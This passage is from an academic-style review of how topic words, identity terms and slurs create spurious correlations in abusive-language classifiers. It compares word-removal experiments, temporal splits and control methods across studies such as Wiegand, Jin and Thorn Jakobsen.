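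### Identity terms, slurs, names and hashtags

Researchers disagree about whether to remove identity terms. Ramponi and Tonelli class "muslim" and "woman" as spurious, because mentioning a group is not hateful. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, point out that "I hate women" is hate speech while "I hate oranges" is not, so the group's name is part of what makes the sentence hateful. The right choice depends on the label, because hate speech needs a target group by definition and abusive language in general does not. Listing identity terms separately and reporting their effect separately is safest, because a drop in performance after removing "Muslims" and "football" together could mean the classifier lost either a misleading clue or information it needed.

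The term "identity terms" can be confusing, because Garg and colleagues use it for negative phrases that refer to a group, which would include slurs. Slurs don't belong on a list of topic words, since they are often the abuse itself, but they aren't reliable evidence of abuse either. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) checked three datasets against lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. They found that 74 percent of the abusive posts in AbuseEval contained none of these words, while 96 percent of the harmless tweets in the Davidson dataset contained at least one. The second figure is partly circular, because the Davidson tweets were collected by searching for words from the same list of slurs.

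Yin and Zubiaga then trained BERT on each dataset. It tended to label posts without these words as harmless, and it wrongly flagged some harmless posts that contained them. False alarms were most common with the Founta dataset, where the words are most strongly tied to the label, and much rarer with Davidson, which has many harmless examples. Annotators make similar mistakes. In the Founta dataset, they labelled a tweet hateful even though it used the n-word in a reclaimed, friendly way. Leaving slurs in the text keeps a topic test focused on topic, but a classifier that passes may still rely too heavily on slurs.

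Personal names can play several roles. In the Twitter arguments, "Smith" points to an event. Wiegand and colleagues found that common Arabic names such as "Azan" and "Nahid" correlate strongly with abuse in a dataset of Facebook posts. Such a name might identify one person under attack or stand for a whole group, and the only way to tell is to read the posts.

A hashtag can combine a topic and an insult in one word. Waseem and Hovy's search terms include "feminazi", which people also use as a hashtag. Deleting it removes both a reference to feminism and an insult to feminists, so part of any drop in performance would come from losing real evidence of abuse. Researchers could split an invented tag such as "#BrainlessReferee" and delete only "referee", but "feminazi" doesn't split into a neutral topic word and an insult.

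### Necessity and sufficiency

Two questions make these decisions less arbitrary. Would the label change without the word, and does the word alone produce the label? Balkır and colleagues call these properties necessity and sufficiency, and define them for a classifier as probabilities. In simplified form, for a word *w*, a text *x* and a classifier *f*:

necessity = P( *f*(*x* with *w* replaced) = harmless, given that *x* contains *w* and *f*(*x*) = abusive )

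sufficiency = P( *f*(*x* with *w* put in) = abusive, given that *x* lacks *w* and *f*(*x*) = harmless )

A good candidate for removal is a word that predicts the label in the dataset but is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to call a text abusive, such as "football". If the label is hate speech, "women" in "I hate women" is a poor candidate, because people would not call the sentence hate speech without it.

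The invented classifier from the first section shows why researchers should test topic words as a group. It flags "That football commentator is brainless", and it still does if a neutral word replaces any one of "football", "commentator" or "brainless", so no single word is necessary. Replacing both topic words, however, lowers the probability of abuse from 0.90 to 0.38, while replacing only "brainless" lowers it to 0.77. The two topic words together are therefore necessary and sufficient for this classifier to flag the sentence, and the insult is neither.

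Balkır and colleagues estimated the two probabilities for six BERT classifiers. They masked random sets of words in hateful sentences about women and Muslims, then had a language model trained only on harmless posts fill the gaps. The sentences came from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences built from templates. The table compares the sufficiency of each group's name with the share of neutral or positive sentences about that group that the classifier wrongly flagged.

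| Training data and label | "women": sufficiency | Wrongly flagged (%) | "Muslims": sufficiency | Wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2 | 0.81 | 78 |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2 | 0.82 | 78 |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2 | 0.74 | 78 |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31 | 0.41 | 22 |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36 | 0.88 | 82 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42 | 0.88 | 96 |

False alarms are generally common where sufficiency is high, but a single importance score can hide this. SHAP, a popular attribution method, gave "Muslims" almost the same average importance in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although one wrongly flagged 78 percent of the harmless sentences and the other 22 percent. Low necessity goes with a different error, which is flagging hostile sentences about objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The Founta abuse classifier had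 the lowest necessity scores for both groups' names, and it flagged 37 percent of these sentences.

Some words, such as those for negative emotions, are relevant to abuse but are neither insults nor topic words. They are neither necessary for abuse, since offensive jokes and stereotypes can lack them, nor sufficient, since "they are oppressed" expresses sympathy. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues, Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, 2023) tested three public classifiers on 140 hateful HateCheck sentences such as "[group] are disgusting" and 140 that object to such remarks. The researchers averaged each classifier's accuracy over all possible thresholds for flagging a text and subtracted the result from 1, so higher scores mean more reliance on the emotion words. Two classifiers scored 0.40 and 0.41. The third, trained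 on the TweetEval dataset, scored 0.50, which is the score of a classifier that cannot distinguish the two kinds of sentence.

The classifiers did better on a smaller set of sentences that used words of disgust about groups such as doctors and teachers, with scores of 0.08, 0.13 and, for TweetEval, 0.36. Nejadgholi and colleagues distinguish this over-reliance on emotion words from a spurious correlation, because these words are relevant to whether a text is abusive. A word such as "disgusting" may therefore rank high on PMI and cause many false alarms, but deleting it would not show whether the classifier depends on topic.

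## Removing the words and measuring the drop

A word-removal test, also called word ablation, compares a classifier's score on full posts with its score after researchers take out a list of words. It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the full text and score it on held-back posts.
2. List the topic words.
3. Take those words out of the posts.
4. Score the classifier again, using the same measure and the same division into training and test posts.
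5. Subtract the new score from the old one.

With *S* for the full-text score and *R* for the score after removal:

drop = *S* − *R*, and relative drop = (*S* − *R*) / *S*

When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from Waseem and Hovy's tweets, the score fell from 80.49 (*S*) to 74.72 (*R*). This is a drop of 5.77 points, or 7.2 percent of *S*.

The relative drop can make a loss look smaller than it is, because even a useless classifier scores well above zero. Always answering "not abusive" would earn a macro F1 of 39.3 on these tweets. Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (HSD stands for hate speech detection), therefore count only the part of each score that lies above the majority baseline, *B*:

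share of the lead kept = (*R* − *B*) / (*S* − *B*)

For the 25 topic words this gives 35.4 / 41.2, or 0.86. The words make up about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary, and without them the classifier lost 14 percent of its lead over a rule that ignores the text.

### Retraining the classifier or leaving it alone

Researchers can remove the topic words from both the training and the test posts and train a new classifier, which shows how well a classifier can do if it never has those words. Or they can keep the old classifier and remove the words only from the test posts, which shows how much that classifier relies on them.

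The invented football classifier shows why the results differ. Without the topic words, it missed "That football commentator is brainless" because "brainless" had a weight of only 1.0 and the classifier relied mostly on the topic words. If the topic words were also removed from the training posts, "brainless" would be one of the best remaining clues. If retraining raised its weight to 2.0 and left the constant at −1.5, the probability would be 0.62, and the classifier would catch both this post and the same insult to a chef.

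Altering only the test posts will therefore usually give the larger drop. Some of that drop may be unrelated to topic, because the broken sentences are unlike any in the classifier's training data. A retrained classifier adapts to the gaps, but it can also learn to use topic words that the researchers left off their list. Wiegand and colleagues retrained, as did most of the researchers whose results follow.

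### Deleting words or replacing them

Deleting topic words can change what a post means. "That football commentator is brainless" becomes "That is brainless", which dismisses an idea rather than insulting a person. The human label "abusive" no longer fits, but a classifier that correctly labels the shortened post non-abusive is still marked wrong.

Replacing topic words with a placeholder, as in "That TOPIC TOPIC is brainless", keeps the length and grammar of the original, and a reader can still guess that the target is a person. But if most posts about football are abusive and only football words are replaced, a retrained classifier can learn to treat TOPIC as a sign of abuse, and the measured drop in performance will be too small.

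Meisenbacher and colleagues tried both methods on the same data, although they removed names and other personal details rather than topic words. They wanted to test whether hate speech classifiers still work when the text no longer reveals who wrote it. Their data included 6,792 tweets by the ten most frequent authors in Waseem and Hovy's collection. They used three tools to find the names, and retrained BERT each time.

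BERT labelled 91.0 percent of the full tweets correctly. Accuracy fell to between 86.2 and 87.2 percent when the names were deleted, depending on the tool, and to between 87.1 and 87.6 percent when they were replaced with placeholders. Placeholders did slightly better with every tool on Twitter, but neither method was consistently ahead on two sets of Reddit comments. The largest difference between the two methods on any dataset was 1.3 points.

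The choice between placeholders and deletion matters much more for how natural the text looks. Meisenbacher and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts a text. With one of the tools, Microsoft's Presidio, placeholders raised the tweets' perplexity from 250 to 273, while deletion raised it to 1,050. The retrained classifier scored almost the same on both versions (87.6 and 87.2), which suggests that it had adapted to the gaps. A classifier trained on intact sentences might do worse on them.

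After Presidio removed names, accuracy on the smaller set of Reddit comments rose from 89.0 to 90.0 percent. The labels probably explain this. A comment in that dataset was labeled hate speech only if it matched a keyword search, so a classifier can do well as long as the keywords remain.

Rewriting the text is an alternative that takes more work. *UNMASK* (2026) instructs a language model to edit a pair of sentences to remove certain telltale patterns while keeping the correct label the same. Swapping in near-synonyms does not count as removal. The same rule would make sense for topic words, since "soccer" reveals the topic as clearly as "football" does.

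### The test on the football tweets

Wiegand and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on abusive language. They used the FastText classifier and the same tenfold cross-validation as in their comparison of six datasets. They removed two lists of words separately: the 25 hand-picked topic words and the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used to collect the tweets.

Without the search terms, F1 fell by 4.16 points, to 76.33. Removing the 25 topic words had caused a larger drop, but Waseem and Hovy had chosen the search terms to find tweets, not for their link to the label, and a classifier could still use them to tell abusive tweets from harmless ones. Wiegand and colleagues take this as further proof that focused sampling introduces bias. But part of the drop may come from losing insults, since "feminazi" was one of the search terms.

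They also say they could get similar results on the Warner and Kumar datasets, but give no figures for these and say the effect is strongest on Waseem and Hovy's tweets.

Removing features from a classifier can raise its score. In *Investigating Multilingual Abusive Language Detection*, Steimel, Dakota and colleagues (2019) used nearly the same tweets to train a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes. With 308,323 features, including short strings of characters, word stems and grammatical relations, it reached a macro F1 of 67.70. When they kept only the 24,350 features most informative about the label, macro F1 rose to 78.36. They had removed features that were little help in predicting abuse, whereas Wiegand and colleagues removed some of the words that predicted it best.

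### A cooking show that arrives late

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on Waseem and Hovy's tweets in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, using a stronger classifier and a second way of dividing the data. They were studying why classifiers do worse on posts newer than their training data, and they suspected that changes in topic were the cause.

Their classifier was a version of RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, that other researchers had trained on eleven English datasets of hate and toxicity. They split 16,906 tweets, posted between April 2013 and January 2016, into a training set (70 percent), a validation set for choosing the best version of the classifier during training (15 percent) and a test set (15 percent).

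For a random split, they assigned tweets to these sets regardless of date. For a chronological split, they trained on the earliest tweets and tested on the latest. They sorted abusive and harmless tweets by date separately, so the share of abuse is the same in every set and cannot explain a difference in scores. They ran every experiment five times and averaged the results.

Macro F1 was already lower on the chronological split (74.71) than on the random split (87.64) before any words were removed. The chronological test set starts in March 2015, and tweets about the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules* hardly appear before that year. In the test tweets, the words most strongly correlated with abuse are "kat", the name of a contestant, and "#mkr", the show's hashtag. In the training tweets, they are "sexist", "women" and "islam".

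A classifier trained on the earlier tweets therefore missed much of the abuse aimed at contestants. It found 40.2 percent of the abusive tweets, compared with 84.0 percent on the random split. One tweet it missed calls Kat "such a horrible person". Jin and colleagues note that it was more likely to classify a tweet about the show correctly if the tweet also contained a gendered word such as "girls".

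Results from other datasets suggest that new subjects, rather than the passage of time alone, cause the drop. The Founta tweets cover only ten days, and the same classifier scored only 0.7 points lower on their chronological split. But BERT also lost only 0.7 points on a dataset of Chinese comments about sexism that spans eight years. Those comments were collected by searching for general terms such as "feminism", not for a particular event or programme.

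### Three lists, two splits

Jin and colleagues then removed topic words from the tweets, using three lists.

They made one list with the topic-modelling method BERTopic. After deleting common words and merging similar topics by hand, they had eight groups with 53 words in all. The words include "football", "commentator" and "mkr", but also "bitch", "dumb", "women" and "muslims". Some of the drop from removing this list may therefore come from losing insults or identity terms.

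For another list, they looked at the five words in each abusive tweet that the classifier gave the most attention, and picked out the topic-related ones by hand. Most were names and hashtags from the cooking show. The last list combined the other two.

| Words removed | Random split: macro F1 | Drop | Chronological split: macro F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.64 | | 74.71 | |
| Topic-model list | 84.75 | 2.89 | 73.21 | 1.50 |
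| Attention list | 84.95 | 2.69 | 75.03 | −0.32 |
| Both lists | 81.76 | 5.88 | 72.11 | 2.60 |

Jin and colleagues write that removal hurt the chronological scores most, but their own figures show the opposite for all three lists. The chronological drop is smaller even as a share of the classifier's lead over the majority baseline, which Steimel and colleagues measured at 40.6 on nearly the same tweets. Removing both lists reduced that lead by 12.5 percent on the random split and 7.6 percent on the chronological one, so the lower starting score on the chronological split does not fully explain its smaller drop.

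A topic word can help a classifier only if it appears in both the training and test data and is linked to the same label in both. Suppose that 30 of 100 abusive test tweets are about a cooking show and contain no insult. With a random split, the training data includes many similar tweets, and the classifier catches all 30. It misses them once the names of the show and its contestants are removed. With a chronological split, the training data contains no tweets about the show, so the classifier misses the same 30 with or without the names. Removing the names then causes no drop, even though the classifier performs worse than it did on the random split.

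Most of the words on the attention list come from a show that the training tweets barely mention, which would explain why removing the list did no damage on the chronological split. The gain of 0.32 points is too small to mean much by itself, because it is an average of five runs and Jin and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied.

On the random split, removing both lists together caused a drop of 5.88 points, slightly more than the 5.58-point sum of their separate drops. One would expect the combined drop to be smaller than the sum, because both lists contain words from the cooking show. A likely reason it was larger is that when only one list is removed, the classifier can still recognise the subject from words on the other. The difference is small, but it agrees with the earlier argument for testing topic words as a group.

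Removing both lists narrowed the gap between the two splits from 12.93 to 9.65 points, but only because the score on the random split fell more than the score on the chronological split, so the classifier did not get better at handling newer tweets.

Random splits and ordinary cross-validation spread every subject across the training and test posts, which is when topic words help most. Wiegand and colleagues measured their 5.77-point drop under these conditions, so it estimates how much the words helped within that collection. The same words would probably have helped less on later tweets about something else.

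### Keeping only function words

A more drastic test removes every word that could name a subject and keeps only function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Nobody has to sort a list of topic words by hand, but this method removes the insults too. It therefore tests whether people use function words differently when they are hostile.

In the master's thesis *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016), Ruster tried this on the debates in which Wikipedia editors decide whether to delete an article. Ruster counted a post as disruptive if Wikipedia blocked its author from editing within a day of the post. To the 21,213 disruptive posts, Ruster added the same number of other posts as constructive examples, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent.

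In tenfold cross-validation, a support vector machine reached 67.73 percent on the full text. When it used only 162 function words, ignoring about 60 percent of the text, it reached 58.34 percent. The drop of 9.39 points is more than half of the classifier's lead over guessing. Most of the words it relied on in the full text were Wikipedia jargon, such as "fancruft", a term for material that interests only devoted fans. Among the function words, "you" was by far the strongest sign of a disruptive post.

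These labels are a poor substitute for human judgement. Wikipedia may have blocked an editor for something written elsewhere, and it blocked some editors for using several accounts, which they can do while writing polite posts. When Ruster asked four people to sort thirty posts, they agreed with the labels only 55 percent of the time on average. The low scores may be due as much to the labels as to the limits of function words.

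One variation shows how easily content words can inflate a full-text score. Ruster replaced the random sample of constructive posts with the earliest ones in the archive. Accuracy on the full text rose to 79.12 percent, but accuracy with function words alone was 60.27 percent, only about two points higher than before, so the drop doubled to 18.85 points. The classifier may have relied on cues that have little to do with being disruptive. Ruster suspects that it picked up remnants of editors' signatures and dated words such as "vanity", which editors used as a term for self-promotion until 2004.

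(In another variation, Ruster merged posts that the same person had written within a day. A naive Bayes classifier then did better with function words alone, at 60.70 percent compared with 55.26. But the support vector machine scored below 50 percent in that experiment, so it is hard to put much weight on the result.)

### Arguments on unfamiliar subjects

The best evidence on what happens when the subject changes comes from argument mining, the task of finding sentences that give reasons for or against something. This task doesn't involve harmful language, but it presents the same difficulty. A classifier should rely on words such as "because" and "if" but may instead learn to rely on topic words such as "guns".

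Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021), in *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, used about 25,000 sentences on eight controversial topics, including abortion, cloning and the minimum wage. They trained a BERT-based classifier to label each sentence as an argument for, an argument against or no argument. They trained it on seven topics and tested it on the eighth, holding out each topic in turn.

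They then replaced all nouns, verbs and adjectives with a placeholder and retrained the classifier. Average macro F1 fell from 64.2 to 48.1. Restoring the 67 replaced words that occur in all eight topics, such as "argument", "fact" and "found", raised the score only to 50.1.

The drop varied widely between topics. Macro F1 fell from 71.5 to 49.2 on cloning but only from 47.3 to 47.2 on abortion, where the nouns, verbs and adjectives that the classifier had learned from the other seven topics barely helped. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues suggest that some topic words carry over between a few related controversies, which would let a classifier do well on a new topic without learning what an argument is.

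To test this, they tried the classifiers on Wikipedia sentences about 50 topics and on online debates about vaccination, both more distant from the original topics. This time the classifier limited to function words and the 67 shared words did better than the one trained on the full text, which had scored 14 points higher on the original topics. The limited classifier scored 67.0 compared with 65.6 on the Wikipedia sentences, and 56.9 compared with 50.4 on the vaccination debates.

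Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, instead kept the topic words and removed the function words, punctuation and markers such as "therefore", which made up about half of each sentence. If classifiers recognised arguments by how people connect their claims, removing these words should have made the classifiers perform much worse.

Removing function words made little difference on most datasets. Feger and colleagues compared four transformers on 17 datasets, and in ten of these the best macro F1 without function words was within five points of the best with them. On the corpus that Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues had used, it fell from 79 to 78. These tests used familiar topics and only two labels, so the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, on that corpus, removing content words lowered performance much more than removing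 function words did.

The one clear exception was a dataset whose makers had identified arguments by five expressions, including "so", "if" and "but". Without these, the best score fell from 96 to 59. In this reversed test, a large drop is a good sign because it means the classifier was using words that ought to matter. It also shows how much the result depends on how the dataset was labelled, since the missing words had practically defined the labels.

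### The results together

The table lists the main results. Scores are macro F1, except that Meisenbacher et al. and Ruster report accuracy. A negative drop means the score went up.

| Study and test data | Words or features removed | Full text | After removal | Drop (points) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegand and colleagues, tweets | 17 search terms | 80.49 | 76.33 | 4.16 | 5.2 |
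| Wiegand and colleagues, tweets | 25 topic words | 80.49 | 74.72 | 5.77 | 7.2 |
| Steimel and colleagues, tweets | Uninformative features | 67.70 | 78.36 | −10.66 | −15.7 |
| Jin and colleagues, random split | Topic-model list | 87.64 | 84.75 | 2.89 | 3.3 |
| Jin and colleagues, random split | Attention list | 87.64 | 84.95 | 2.69 | 3.1 |
| Jin and colleagues, random split | Both lists | 87.64 | 81.76 | 5.88 | 6.7 |
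| Jin and colleagues, chronological split | Topic-model list | 74.71 | 73.21 | 1.50 | 2.0 |
| Jin and colleagues, chronological split | Attention list | 74.71 | 75.03 | −0.32 | −0.4 |
| Jin and colleagues, chronological split | Both lists | 74.71 | 72.11 | 2.60 | 3.5 |
| Meisenbacher and colleagues, tweets | Names, deleted (Presidio) | 91.0 | 87.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Meisenbacher and colleagues, tweets | Names, replaced (Presidio) | 91.0 | 87.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
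| Ruster, deletion debates | All but function words | 67.73 | 58.34 | 9.39 | 13.9 |
| Ruster, earliest constructive posts | All but function words | 79.12 | 60.27 | 18.85 | 23.8 |
| Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, held-out topics | Nouns, verbs, adjectives | 64.2 | 48.1 | 16.1 | 25.1 |
| Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, held-out topics | The same, except 67 shared words | 64.2 | 50.1 | 14.1 | 22.0 |
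| Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, Wikipedia sentences | The same, except 67 shared words | 65.6 | 67.0 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, vaccination debates | The same, except 67 shared words | 50.4 | 56.9 | −6.5 | −12.9 |
| Feger and colleagues, eight-topic corpus | Function words | 79 | 78 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Feger and colleagues, five-expression dataset | Function words | 96 | 59 | 37 | 38.5 |

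## What a drop in score does and does not show

When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from the football-heavy tweets, F1 fell by 5.77 points. The drop shows that the words helped a classifier predict the labels in that collection, but not that the link between the words and the labels was spurious. The words may have been real evidence of abuse, deleting them may have damaged the text, or removing any equally common words might have lowered F1 just as much.

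### Words that are real evidence

Suppose 100 posts contain the word "clown". Fifty are about politics, and 40 of those are abusive. The other 50 are about children's parties, and two of those are abusive. With the topic words, a classifier can flag the political posts and pass the party posts, which gets 88 of the 100 right. Without the topic words, the posts look alike, and the classifier does best by calling them all harmless. That gets 58 right, so accuracy falls by 30 percentage points.

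The score drops 30 points whether the classifier has lost useful evidence or a spurious link. If people on the platform really do use "clown" this way, the evidence was useful because the topic words helped to show what the word meant. The link is spurious if the researchers' search happened to favour political posts full of insults.

Researchers also disagree about which correlations are spurious. *Competency Problems* takes the strictest view, that no single word should predict the label on its own in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" mostly occurs in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not rely on the word alone, because the reviewer might be negating it or being sarcastic. On this view, even the link between "brainless" and abuse is spurious, so a drop in score could not distinguish topic words from insults.

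The same paper models how data collection creates such links. Suppose a word occurs equally often under two labels, but collectors discard a fraction *r* of the examples with one of those labels. The other label's share of the word's uses then rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.5, the share is 67 percent, and collecting more examples in the same way does not change it.

Eisenstein replies that "pizza" and "amazing" are different cases, even if both go with positive reviews. In Eisenstein's toy example, half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and a number α sets how strongly the reviewers prefer pizza. The positive share of pizza reviews is (1 + α)/2, which is 80 percent when α is 0.6 and 20 percent for a group with the opposite taste, where α is −0.6. A classifier that learned from the first group to treat "pizza" as praise would do badly on the second, while "amazing"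 would mean the same to both. Eisenstein considers the correlations of words like "pizza" the ones worth removing, and "football" is another such word.

The toy example also covers the reverse case. If "not" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, it has no correlation with the label, but deleting it still turns "not amazing" into praise. Removing words with a PMI of zero can therefore lower a score too.

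Joshi and colleagues add that a word can be linked to a label both because it helps determine the label and because the way people collected the data strengthened the link. Identity terms in hate speech datasets are a likely example. Readers need a group's name to judge whether a text is hateful, but collecting texts by searching for that name can make it look like a sign of hate wherever it occurs. The drop in score after removing the name would combine the two effects.

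### Damaged text

Deleting topic words can lower a classifier's score even if it never relied on them, because some posts no longer fit their labels. Suppose a classifier catches 80 of 100 abusive posts, and ten of those 80 no longer attack anyone once the topic words are gone. If the classifier correctly labels those ten as not abusive, its measured recall falls from 80 to 70 percent.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much unfamiliar input alone can hurt an image classifier. ResNet-50 labelled 76.68 percent of intact pictures correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each picture with a fixed colour value, without retraining the classifier, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. New classifiers trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. So about 63 of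 the 76 points lost came from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance, and only 13 from missing information.

Neighbouring pixels probably repeat one another more than neighbouring words do, so the proportions would differ for text. Still, this is a good reason to retrain, as Wiegand and colleagues did. But as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained classifier is no longer the one researchers set out to examine.

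### The missing control

Some loss is likely whichever words researchers remove, simply because the classifier has less text to work with. To allow for this, they can remove random words as well. For each topic word, they pick at random a word that has nothing to do with the topic but occurs in about as many posts. They repeat the draw to get *m* random lists, remove each list in a separate run, and compare:

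adjusted drop = *D*(topic) − [*D*(random 1) + … + *D*(random *m*)] / *m*

Here *D* is the drop for each list. Suppose removing the topic words lowers F1 by 6 points, from 80 to 74. If removing a random list lowers F1 by 1 point on average across 20 lists, the adjusted drop is 5 points. If the random average is 5 points, the adjusted drop is 1, and most of the apparent topic effect comes from losing that much text, whichever words are removed. The spread of the random results also matters, since an adjusted drop of 1 means little if the drops for individual random lists range from 3 to 7 points.

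Wiegand and colleagues do not report this control. They point out that the words they removed make up only about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary, but each word counts once in that figure, however often people use it. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, so twenty-five words drawn without regard to frequency would hardly appear in the tweets, whereas "football" and "sport" appear very often. The 4.16-point drop for the search terms cannot serve as a baseline either, because Wiegand and colleagues suspected those terms of bias too. The three lists that Jin and colleagues compared have the same limitation, because all were meant to capture topics.

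Removing the 25 words would probably lower the score more than removing random words, since the 25 come from the 100 words most strongly linked to abuse. We don't know how much of the 5.77-point drop would remain after subtracting the drop from removing random words. Even a large remaining drop would not show whether the 25 words were real evidence of abuse, because removing a list of insults would also produce one.

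Controls of this kind can change a conclusion. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) tested whether hate speech against socially dominant groups acts as noise that makes other hate speech harder to detect. The researchers removed this hate speech from seven datasets and, as a control, separately removed hate speech against other groups that was about equally frequent. On HateXplain, either removal improved performance significantly. The control removal also improved performance on Civil Comments and reduced it on a third dataset. The researchers concluded that they had no convincing evidence that hate against dominant groups is noise. Hooker and colleagues compared methods for finding the most important pixels with random removal, and several popular methods did no better than random removal.

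### Why a small drop proves little

Related words left in the text can hide a classifier's dependence on topic. Suppose 90 abusive tweets contain no insults, so a classifier can catch them only by their topic. Thirty contain "football" and "referee", thirty contain "football" and "stadium", and thirty contain "referee" and "stadium". If only "football" is removed, every tweet still contains "referee" or "stadium", so the classifier may still catch them all.

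| Words removed | Tweets still recognisable by subject |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| football | 90 |
| football, referee | 60 |
| football, referee, stadium | 0 |

Removing the most obvious topic word has no effect here, although the classifier depends entirely on topic. Hooker and colleagues describe the same problem, noting that accuracy may hold steady until a researcher has removed a complete set of interchangeable features. They recommend removing features in stages and looking for a sudden fall. With topic words, that would mean removing the top 10, 25, 50 and then 100 words on a list instead of choosing one cutoff. The drop of 5.77 points may understate the classifier's dependence on topic because other biased words remained in the tweets, or overstate it because there was no random control.

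Researchers can also estimate, without listing any words, how much topic could contribute. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (2023) proposes a "topic floor" for this purpose and applies it to telling translated text from original text. A topic model sorts the texts into topics without using their labels. Each topic then gets its most common label, and the topic floor is the share of texts that this rule labels correctly.

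In the invented dataset of cooking and gaming posts from earlier, the topic floor is 75 percent, while always answering "harmless" gives 65 percent accuracy. If a classifier reached 90 percent, at least 15 of those points would have to come from something other than topic. The topic floor depends on how finely the model divides the topics, and it would reach 100 percent if every text were its own topic. It also limits only what topic could explain, so even where the floor is high, a classifier might still be relying on insults.

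### New tweets about football

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by testing the classifier on different text instead of removing words. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish two kinds of test. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, such as replacing "football" with "tennis", and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes a minimal change that should flip the label, such as replacing "brainless" with "superb", and checks whether the prediction flips.

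Wiegand and colleagues collected 500 new tweets about football or sport, which serve a similar purpose to an invariance test. Their classifier wrongly flagged at least 325 of them, or at least 68 percent of the harmless ones. These mistakes are much better evidence of harmful reliance on topic than the 5.77-point drop in score.

Wiegand and colleagues do not report how many harmless tweets on other subjects the classifier flags. More than a third of its training tweets were abusive, so it may flag too many tweets on any subject. Sport would account for about 48 points of the false-alarm rate if the classifier flagged 20 percent of harmless tweets on other subjects, but only about 8 points if it flagged 60 percent.

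Ordinary test sets tend to hide such errors. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, therefore divide the test set into examples where a suspect word points to the right label and examples where it misleads. Here is an invented case with 900 examples of the one kind and 100 of the other:

| | Word helps (900) | Word misleads (100) | All (1,000) |
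|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, full text | 855 (95%) | 30 (30%) | 885 (88.5%) |
| Correct, word removed | 792 (88%) | 70 (70%) | 862 (86.2%) |

Removing the word lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points, but the classifier does far better on the examples where the word used to cause errors. Overall accuracy alone would suggest only that the classifier got worse.

Test sets built to expose a shortcut can exaggerate it. Joshi and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers tend to answer "yes" when the two sentences share many words. RoBERTa was tested on two sets of pairs that share words but where the answer is "no", and got 56.2 percent right on one and 93.6 percent on the other. The harder set used grammar that was rare in the training data, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", which partly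 explains the low score. The football tweets are less likely to have this problem because people did not write them to trip up a classifier.

### Tests on other datasets

Wiegand and colleagues also trained a classifier on each of their six datasets and tested it on the other five. The averages below are plain means of the five scores.

| Training data | F1 at home | F1 elsewhere, lowest to highest | F1 elsewhere, average | Average drop |
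|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 88.2 | 60.3 to 85.8 | 69.7 | 18.5 |
| Founta | 87.3 | 61.3 to 84.7 | 69.4 | 17.9 |
| Razavi | 83.3 | 60.2 to 73.3 | 65.6 | 17.7 |
| Warner | 71.8 | 49.3 to 61.8 | 54.9 | 16.9 |
| Waseem | 80.5 | 53.0 to 61.7 | 58.4 | 22.1 |
| Kumar | 70.4 | 55.7 to 69.3 | 62.6 | 7.8 |

The Waseem data produced the largest average drop, which Wiegand and colleagues take as confirmation that bias inflated the classifier's score on that dataset. But the Kumar data, which also came from focused sampling, produced by far the smallest drop. The size of a drop depends partly on how hard the other datasets are. A classifier trained on Kumar's difficult Facebook posts scores low on those posts and is then tested on easier material.

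Comparing classifiers on the same test set avoids this problem. On Founta's tweets, training on Kaggle's Wikipedia comments gives 85.8, almost as good as training on Founta's own data (87.3). On Waseem and Hovy's tweets, no outside training set gives more than 64.8, compared with 80.5 for training on Waseem and Hovy's own data. Classifiers trained on other datasets miss something specific to those tweets, which could be the topics, the authors or the meaning of the labels.

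Differing definitions of abuse can cause a large drop in score on their own. Suppose one dataset counts every insult as abuse and another counts only sexism. Of 100 posts in the second dataset, 30 contain sexist insults, 20 contain only other insults and 50 are harmless. A classifier that has learned the first definition perfectly flags the 50 posts with insults, but 20 of those are false alarms under the second definition. Precision is 60 percent and recall is 100 percent, so F1 is 75 percent, even though the classifier does not rely on topic.

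Something like this happens in real data. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko note that Waseem and Hovy's "neither" class includes tweets that are abusive but not sexist or racist, so they left that class out of their tests. Their Wikipedia training data uses a different standard, counting a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

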